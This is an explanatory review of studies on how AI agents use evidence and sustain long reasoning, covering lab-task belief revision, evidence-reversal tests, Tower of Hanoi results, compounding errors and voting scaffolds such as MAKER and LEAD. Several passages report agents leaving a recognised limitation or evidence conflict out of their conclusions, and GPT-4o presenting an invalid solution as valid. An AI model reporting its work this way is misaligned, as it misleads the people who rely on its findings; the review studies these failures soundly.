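| Never updated a belief | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | not given | 23% | 24% | 8% |
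| Tested one hypothesis in several ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The figures for individual models are uncertain. The appendix text gives rates of revision after a refutation of only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table gives higher figures, which fit the overall 26% much better.

A trace counts toward the 68% if it contains even one unused result, so the figure doesn't mean that agents ignored most of their evidence. An average run of the ion task has about 39 messages. An agent that runs more tests has more chances to leave a result unused, which may be why Claude had both the highest rate of ignored evidence and the best results. Every reply from a tool also counts as evidence, even a confirmation that a file has been saved. This may help explain why the rate was higher in routine work (82%) than in hypothesis-driven tasks (60%).

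The 71% also needs a comparison, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and many routine tasks have no rival hypotheses. Cases in which the evidence contradicted the agent are more informative. Claude revised its belief in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it seems to have revised more often than not when it recognised a conflict. GPT-4o revised its belief about as often as it left a contradiction unresolved.

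### Can a model do the labelling?

Three experts checked the labels in 25 traces. They agreed with Claude's labels 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.067, because they accepted nearly every label and so would have agreed on most of them by chance. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore prefer an adjusted kappa, which is 0.853. With two possible ratings, this equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement, so it adds no information beyond the 92.6%.

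A bigger problem is that these checks seem to cover only the labels and links that Claude produced, while ignored evidence is defined by a missing link. Claude was told to leave out a link if it was uncertain. It also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed conclusions that the agent drew much later. Both would make agents appear to ignore more evidence than they did.

An agent may also use a result without recording that it did. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a planning agent that went from hypotheses to tests to evidence to further hypotheses, but never wrote down a revised belief. Its next hypothesis may still have depended on the evidence. The paper proposes a protocol that makes the agent record each hypothesis, its probability and the evidence for it. This would make revisions easier to check, though it might not improve them.

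Separate human labels support the claim that reasoning errors were common. Two experts labelled 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, using a different list of behaviours. In Claude's ReAct traces, they marked 319 cases of wrong reasoning and 255 of repeating tool calls without using new information. But they also marked 413 attempts to check a result and only 61 places where a needed check was missing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent hardly tested anything.

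### Predicting laboratory success from test questions

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave the three models multiple-choice questions about each field, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. One reasoning question describes a black salt that dissolves in nitric acid to give a green solution, which forms a red solid with a reagent called DMG. It then asks which of four statements about the salt is true. This is close to a step in the ion task, except that the model doesn't choose the tests.

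To turn the answers into a measure of ability, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

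They then predicted success as an agent from these abilities, the field, the difficulty of the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance in success that the statistical model explained, field and difficulty together for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Better reasoning on the questions was associated with more success as an agent in all 16 combinations of field and difficulty.

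This is direct evidence that reasoning ability carries over from questions to agentic tasks, and it covers a wider range of work than the earlier cases. But it rests on only three models, which differ in many ways besides reasoning. If the model that reasons best also follows formats best and persists longest, the analysis will count the effects of all three as reasoning. The method also estimates a model's ability in one field partly from its answers in others, so the measure partly reflects which model is being tested. The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model as a whole.

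Scores in individual fields show that reasoning and agent performance can be only loosely related. Each cell below gives a model's score on the reasoning questions, then its success as an agent at the easiest level, first in ReAct and then with tool calling.

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ions in a solution | 70%; 60%, 56% | 30%; 6%, 6% | 60%; 16%, 16% |
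| Structure of a molecule | 31%; 42%, 25% | 14%; 2%, 6% | 31%; 4%, 6% |
| Molecular simulation | 95%; 53%, 80% | 95%; 7%, 13% | 95%; 7%, 60% |
| Building a model surface | 90%; 100%, 100% | 90%; 87%, 100% | 86%; 0%, 100% |

All three models got 95% of the simulation questions right, but their success rates as agents ranged from 7% to 80%. Claude and GPT-OSS-120B tied on the molecular structure questions, yet in ReAct Claude solved ten times as many of the tasks. Each field has only 20 to 29 reasoning questions, so small differences in those scores mean little. Still, a model could clearly do well on the questions and fail at the tasks. The analysis compares levels of ability rather than particular errors, so it can't show that a model repeated its wrong inferences from the questions in the laboratory.

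### What the 1.5% for the scaffold means

Ríos-García and colleagues compared two simple loops that differ mainly in how the model expresses its commands, so the small share for the scaffold does not show that scaffolds hardly matter. They deliberately left out scaffolds that plan ahead, summarise earlier work or divide a task between several agents. Their software, Corral, includes a planning scaffold and one that makes the model reflect on its work, but they used neither in this experiment. More elaborate scaffolds can have much larger effects, as one did for o1-preview in the machine-learning competitions.

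Even these two loops sometimes gave opposite results. GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded at building a surface in ReAct and always succeeded with tool calling. Formatting is a likely cause, since 41% of this model's traces contained malformed commands, compared with 0.5% of Claude's, and the scaffolds did not repair them. Claude did better in ReAct on the middle level of the ion task (46%, against 22% with tool calling). The statistical model estimates one average scaffold effect across all models and fields, so differences in opposite directions partly cancel out.

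### Starting from a half-finished run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help agents. They saved successful and failed runs, then had agents continue from partway through one of them. The software repeated the earlier run's tool calls, so the agent had real results in its context. Nothing indicated that another run had chosen those steps.

In routine work, such as training a program to predict the properties of a material, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. In the ion and molecule tasks and in planning how to make a molecule, success rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

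Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffolding alone can't repair the reasoning, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. In the first two steps of an ion analysis, the agent may only look up the candidates and reagents, which it would also do in a failing run. An agent that starts one step before the end already has all the test results and their interpretation, so it has little left to do except submit the answer. The agent is most likely to learn something from the middle steps, which the experiment did not test separately. Targeted help has also worked elsewhere. Prompts to look for counterexamples improved rule discovery in models that reason before answering.

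When agents continued from near the end of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less in the ion and molecule tasks but stayed at 40% or more in the property-prediction task. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest that the earlier wrong reasoning anchors the agent. A simpler possible cause in the ion task is that repeating the failed run's tests uses up sample and may leave too little to discover the mistake.

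### Succeeding every time

The same experiment measured reliability with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent with a 50% chance per attempt has a pass^5 of 0.5^5, or about 3%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the same agent has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Pass^k suits a laboratory that acts on every result, while pass@k suits one that can easily recognise the right answer among several.

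Over a set of tasks, pass^k also depends on how the successes are spread among them. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its average success rate and its pass^5 are both 50%. A steep fall in pass^k as k increases therefore means that the agent succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others.

In the ion and molecule tasks, pass^k fell below 5% within four to six attempts, partly because Ríos-García and colleagues picked tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so that they would have both successful and failed runs to replay. Even a task solved in 80% of attempts has a pass^5 of only 33%. The result shows that agents were unreliable on tasks of middling difficulty, but it may overstate how unreliable they were in these fields as a whole.

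### Reversing the evidence

An agent can give the right answer without using its evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this by changing the evidence, so they did not need to interpret the agent's written reasoning. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data. In one, the agent must choose which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon (the answer is PECAM1).

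Each question came with several versions of the data. A harmless edit reordered the cells and genes. A withdrawal removed the evidence, in this case by deleting PECAM1. A reversal made the data support another option, in this case by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7.

In all 16 runs on this question, the agents chose PECAM1 from the original data. They chose it again in every run after it was deleted, although Claude Haiku 4.5 stated in 3 of them that the data couldn't settle the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and picked it as "the only option left". After the swap, the agents changed to PAX7 in 5 runs and kept PECAM1 in 11.

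Zhang and Li count a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also passes two tests. When the evidence is withdrawn, the agent must change its answer or say that the data don't support one. When the evidence is reversed, it must give the newly supported answer. All 16 runs answered this question correctly, but only the three Haiku runs passed both tests, so accuracy was 100% and evidence-grounded accuracy was 19%.

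The table gives the results for all 18 questions. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and the GPT models ran in OpenAI's, Codex.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
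| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but only 41% when the answer had to follow the evidence. Harmless edits changed their answers no more often than repeating a run did. Haiku led partly because, when evidence was withdrawn, it changed its answer without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that required agents to say so, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

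This is partly because the questions forced agents to choose an option even when the data were insufficient to tell which was right. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the credit Claude agents got for the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%, with no loss of accuracy on intact data.

Keeping the old answer after a reversal may also be reasonable. Suppose an agent's background knowledge makes PECAM1 10,000 times as likely as PAX7 to be the right marker, and one dataset in 1,000 has its labels swapped. Suppose also that the data would certainly point to PAX7 if PAX7 were right. The reversed data then favour PAX7 by 1,000 to 1, but PECAM1 is still 10 times as likely, so the agent should keep its answer and report a probable labelling error.

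But in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. The agents also didn't do much better when the reversed data looked ordinary, as with a shift in the proportions of cell types. They followed such reversals in 67% of runs, compared with 61% for all reversals.

On ten questions, Zhang and Li replaced each gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data hardly changed (94% to 91%). They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could therefore analyse the data well enough, but what they already knew often outweighed it.

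Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a conclusion isn't justified if the agent ignored evidence in reaching it, even if the conclusion is right. One can object that other people can check a result without knowing how the agent found it, as a chemist could by repeating an ion test. This objection is weakest in cases like the reversed data. An agent that relies on what it already knows will do well on published findings, and worst when the data contain something unexpected, because there is no known answer to check its conclusion against.

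Zhang and Li also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, giving it the agents' traces from the same experiment and the original answer key. It usually rated runs that ignored reversed data above runs that followed them. When instructed to reward only answers that the agent's own analysis supported, it reversed its preference in most comparisons. Its judgement depended heavily on the prompt, as Beesetty's labels for mathematical errors did.

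### Later models in the laboratory

Later models do much better at some hypothesis-driven work. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), where models must discover unfamiliar laws of physics, GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 26.4% of single attempts and GPT-5.5 in 21.7%. With five attempts per problem, Opus 4.7 solved 50% of the problems at least once. If it had the same 26.4% chance on every problem, that figure would be about 78%, so its successes were concentrated on some of the problems. The rates that Ríos-García and colleagues found for three older models are therefore a poor guide to current ones.

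Current models can also do the mathematics of updating beliefs. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answer without reasoning violate Bayes' rule when they update probabilities, but modern reasoning models calculate exact updated probabilities when an exact answer exists, and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of data. With tools, they also correctly approximate the answers in harder cases. The paper suggests that this may make special scaffolds for updating beliefs unnecessary. That would follow only if agents also recognised which results bear on which hypotheses and updated their beliefs without being asked.

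Several other tests suggest that newer models still have trouble with this. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on 203 life sciences tasks. In one task, the default setting of an analysis program runs without an error but breaks up the broad regions of DNA that the agent is meant to find. Across the models, only 34.2% of attempts at such analysis tasks got a perfect score. Agents sometimes recognised a limitation and then left it out of their conclusions, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the isopropyl ester. They also lost points for rejecting sound data.

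Completing a whole investigation is harder than doing its parts. In the physics projects of *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the work of formulating a problem but only 52.8% of the work on mechanisms. It reached a complete conclusion supported by evidence in 32.7% of attempts, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.3% for Kimi K3.

*LabOPBench* (2026) separates misreading evidence from failing to act on it. Experts sorted the errors that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made in decisions about organic chemistry experiments. In 40.0% of the errors, the model missed or misread the evidence. In another 35.8%, its explanation or recommendation conflicted with the state of the experiment. For example, one model advised removing the solid from a sample and analysing only the liquid, although a representative sample needed both.

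## Long sequences of moves, with and without tools

A program can check every move in a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, whereas someone has to judge whether each step in a laboratory task was sound. Researchers can also make the puzzle longer without changing its rules.

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of *n* disks on A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to C one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to B, the largest to C, and then the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2^n − 1. Three disks take seven moves: disk 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C, 1 to C. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

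### A collapse at seven or eight disks

In June 2025, Apple researchers, including several who had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They asked three reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to write out full solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with 25 attempts at each size. The task was static, although the answer was a long list of actions. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to almost zero with more.

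Two other results seemed to point to a weakness in reasoning. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to follow it. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalisable reasoning beyond a certain level of complexity.

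### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

The paper drew several replies within weeks. One objection was that the models had run out of tokens. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimated that each move takes about eight tokens. At that rate, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would take about 65,500 tokens, which is over the limit of 64,000.

This explains failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at eight disks, where the 255 moves need only about 2,000 tokens. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so with ten. They also ruled out random sampling as the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling and none when they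 made it always choose the most probable next token.

Another objection was that some cases of River Crossing are impossible to solve. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases as well. They noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

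Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that such tests fail to separate "reasoning from typing". The same models could write a short function that prints the whole Hanoi solution. This shows that they knew the method or remembered a textbook program, not that they could carry out the method themselves.

Khan and colleagues gave a Python interpreter to two models Apple had not tested, o4-mini and GPT-4o, and used River Crossing instead of Hanoi. Without tools, o4-mini failed on the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, and in some chats it labeled solvable puzzles logically impossible. With Python, both models solved the five-pair puzzle by writing a program that searched the possible crossings.

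With 20 pairs and a boat for four, such a search was no longer practical. GPT-4o ran a plausible shortcut and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini also started with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to one that worked. The evidence comes from a handful of chats, so it shows that these models can behave this way but not how often they do. Still, the interpreter stopped the models from losing track of who was on which bank, and it exposed another weakness in GPT-4o, which didn't check its plan.

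Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that running a well-known program shows little about it. That is a fair defence of their experiment, but an agent with an interpreter rarely has to write out 255 moves by hand, so the static result is a poor predictor of how it would do on this puzzle.

### How small errors add up

A model can fail a long puzzle even if its method is correct. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of *m* correct moves in a row is p^m. This is the same arithmetic as pass^k, applied to the steps of one run instead of separate attempts.

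| Accuracy per move | 31 moves (5 disks) | 100 moves | 1,023 moves (10 disks) | 1,048,575 moves (20 disks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 37% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 36% | almost 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | almost 0 |
| 99.9999% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 35% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success *s*:

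H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely change its score on a test of single questions, therefore lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that one error does not make another more likely, and that nobody corrects mistakes. The Hanoi results don't quite fit the first assumption. A model that makes its first error at around move 100 has an error rate of roughly 1% per move, so it should solve the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. It also went wrong earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten.

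Accumulated error can nevertheless account for much of the collapse. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, which prevented them from reciting a memorised answer. Accuracy collapsed as before, and a formula for many small random errors fitted the curve. The fit doesn't prove that such errors caused the collapse, but it shows that accuracy can drop suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning.

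Feedback relaxes the third assumption. Suppose a model gets 1% of its moves wrong, and a checker catches nine in ten of those errors and lets it try again. Its error rate then falls to about 0.1% per move, and its chance of finishing the ten-disk puzzle rises from 0.003% to about 36%. A player can also undo any legal move in Hanoi, so an agent that notices a mistake can recover by making extra moves, whereas a static answer fails if it contains one illegal move.

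### Errors that lead to more errors

To test whether one error makes another more likely, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "chair" is −6, the total is 14 after "apple" and 8 after "chair".

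Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%, so the models got worse as they went on.

The cause could have been the growing context or the errors in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then testing the model at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a clean history, the largest models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. Their accuracy fell as the share of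 wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less prone to this than smaller ones.

Reasoning models avoided the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in their context. The set-up may also explain the result, because it deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh.

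For models without reasoning, the most effective remedy was to keep only the last few turns in context. This worked because the latest total contains everything the model needs, whereas an agent usually needs information from earlier turns too. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checking produced errors and used up context.

The same thing may happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that the agent had compounded its own mistakes in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household chores described in text). These are rough estimates. An agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be copying its earlier errors, or it may just lack a better strategy.

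They also measured how many additions a model could do in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps. Addition is an easy case, because the numbers can be added in any order. Models without a chain of thought also failed at multiplying matrices, where order matters, and reasoning again helped substantially.

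### Keeping track of an arrangement

A running total is a simple example of state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of something that changes with every step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a harder example. Its main test gives the model a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and asks for a series of swaps between neighbours that produces a target order. For example, you can turn 3 1 2 into 1 2 3 by swapping the first two items and then the last two.

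On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, the 12 models tested solved between 17% and 42% with chain of thought alone, and between 76% and 94% with a tool. The table shows results for four of the models, including their results when the prompt stated how many swaps the shortest solution needed.

| Model | Chain of thought | Told the number of swaps | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 78.3% |
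| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 93.1% |

The tool was a program that finds the exact solution, so the model only had to give it the puzzle correctly and copy out the answer. The remaining failures came from mistakes in these two steps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is therefore the most a tool could contribute. An agent that had to write the solver itself, as o4-mini did for River Crossing, might gain less.

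They also claim that the weakness comes from the architecture of the models. In their account, the attention mechanism spreads itself more thinly as the chain of thought grows, so each step is more error-prone than the last. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step:

P(no error in *m* steps) ≤ exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

Accuracy falls to 50% at 22 steps, whereas with a constant error rate of 2% per step it would have fallen to 50% at about 35. Guo and colleagues call the point at which a model's accuracy falls to 50% its "deterministic horizon" and place it between 19 and 31 steps for all 12 models.

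The paper's main evidence for a ceiling is that training barely moved it. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length raised its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and encouraging models to reason for longer added about one point. But the training experiment covers only one small model and one modest set of examples. The link between the horizon and the width of the network is based on four models, and their total size predicts the horizon at least as well as width does. The paper estimates that the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, so their true horizons may be longer.

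A fixed ceiling of 19 to 31 steps is hard to defend given results from other tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct Hanoi moves before its first error in the ten-disk puzzle, and GPT-5 did 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy. Both tasks fit Guo and colleagues' description of state tracking, since a single wrong step spoils the result. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a total is easier to remember than the order of 16 items, but they suggest that the limit depends heavily on the task and on how a model was trained. Even in Guo and colleagues' paper, o3-mini had a longer horizon (31) than o3 (29) or Claude Opus 4.5 (27), which they attribute to o3-mini's way of reasoning.

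*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and still reports a sharp collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi once the solution is longer than a model can keep track of. The measurement in *The Deterministic Horizon* is good evidence that the models tested should hand exact bookkeeping to a program, but weak evidence that all models of this type will always need to.

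### Puzzles played one step at a time

An agent can also get help from the task itself if it sees the result of each move before choosing the next. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an environment called Spatial-Gym. Eight models had to find paths through grid puzzles under constraints. They gave the whole path at once, moved one step at a time, or moved one step at a time with the option of going back.

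The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16.0% of the puzzles, while people solved 98.0%. Even when they moved in steps, models that wrote a long chain of thought were three to five times as accurate as those that didn't. The models also did not reason more on harder puzzles, much as the Apple group had found near the point of collapse. Showing vision models a picture of the grid cut their solve rate by 73%. GPT-OSS 120B is an open-weight model from 2025, so the gap between people and the best models of late 2026 may be much smaller.

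In this kind of puzzle, an early step can make a later constraint impossible to satisfy, and seeing the new position doesn't necessarily reveal the mistake. Feedback is more useful when it shows whether a move was right. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares direct answers with agentic runs on logic puzzles in which a program can verify each step. The gains from working as an agent ranged from 4.8 percentage points for models that already reason well to 30.0 for one without an internal chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was at the lower end, rising from 28.6% to 33.3% on the same 84 puzzles, a difference of four puzzles that could be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, since a model that checks its work while reasoning should gain less from an outside check.

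### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a group at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas solved the twenty-disk puzzle with a small, cheap model that does not reason at length. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a scaffold called MAKER, which made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini. For each move, it works like this:

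1. The scaffold starts a new call to the model. The prompt contains the solution method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the run.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The scaffold throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
4. It repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other.
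5. It accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next call.

The fresh prompt prevents old errors and a long context from affecting the next move. The voting deals with the errors that remain. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, then an answer that wins by *k* votes is correct with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

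If *p* is 99.9%, the model has practically no chance of finishing a million moves with a single vote per move. With a lead of two votes, it finishes about 35% of the time, and with a lead of three, 99.9% of the time. A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen positions, and it never got the same one wrong both times. Discarding long or badly formatted answers was important for independence, because these often came from reasoning that had gone wrong, and several could contain the same mistake. One position still took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

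Sinha and colleagues also tried voting in the running-total task, but it hardly helped Gemma 3, probably because all the votes came from the same growing history. A history full of errors pushes every vote in the same direction, and a majority can't correct an error that most of the votes share.

MAKER works without comparing moves with the right answer because the researchers had specified the task completely in advance. They supplied the method, so no call had to plan. They knew what counted as one step, and a short list of disks contained all the information the next call needed. Each step had a single correct answer, so the scaffold could count votes by matching identical text. If a program can check each move directly, the task is even easier, because one correct answer is enough and the scaffold can retry until it gets one.

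Few of the agents in the earlier cases were in this position. An agent looking for facts about Kelly and Becky's purchases can't list its searches beforehand, and two good queries may have no words in common. In the ion task, the right next test depends on the result of the last one. Voting on such steps would need a way to decide which answers are equivalent, and it would still fail wherever the model's most common answer is wrong.

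### When most of the votes are wrong

That last problem occurs even in puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same combination of single moves and voting to Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides by sliding into an empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than Hanoi, but checkers can't go backwards, so a wrong move can make it unsolvable. As with MAKER, the prompt explained the method.

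In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, nearly all steps were easy, but the model was wrong more than half the time at a few of them. At those steps, taking more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The models usually picked a suitable move but then miscopied the board. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. This closely resembles the weakness in counting repeated letters on static tasks, but here a miscount ends the run. The error doesn't arise in Tower of Hanoi because every disk has its own number.

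The remedy in LEAD is to look ahead. The scaffold first collects several votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before. The scaffold discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and counts the rest as votes. A different starting point can get the model past a hard step. GPT-5.2 got one position right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

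| Model and checkers per side | Moves | Single moves | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might need less help at a higher setting. The help also uses many tokens. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution, or about 36,000 per move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers, like the disks in Hanoi, might prevent many of the copying errors, but have not tested this.

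## The same model in different scaffolds

With MAKER, a small model completed a million moves, whereas the choice between two similar loops accounted for only 1.5% of the explained differences in the laboratory experiments. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has tested some of the best models of late 2026, each in scaffolds that differ more than those two loops, and the results show how much a scaffold can matter.

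### Puzzles to solve and games to figure out

ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a very simple puzzle, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest. Real puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes on average. For every puzzle, at least two members of the public found the solution, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

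ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses games instead. In the games *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

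The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so planning before a move doesn't lower an agent's score, but trying everything until something works does. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Frontier models scored below 1% in March. The table shows some later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, with the month of each entry.

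| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 100% |

The static score does not predict the interactive score well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are about two points apart on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. This is not a paired comparison, because the games test exploration and memory as well as finding rules. The last column also mixes results from two scaffolds.

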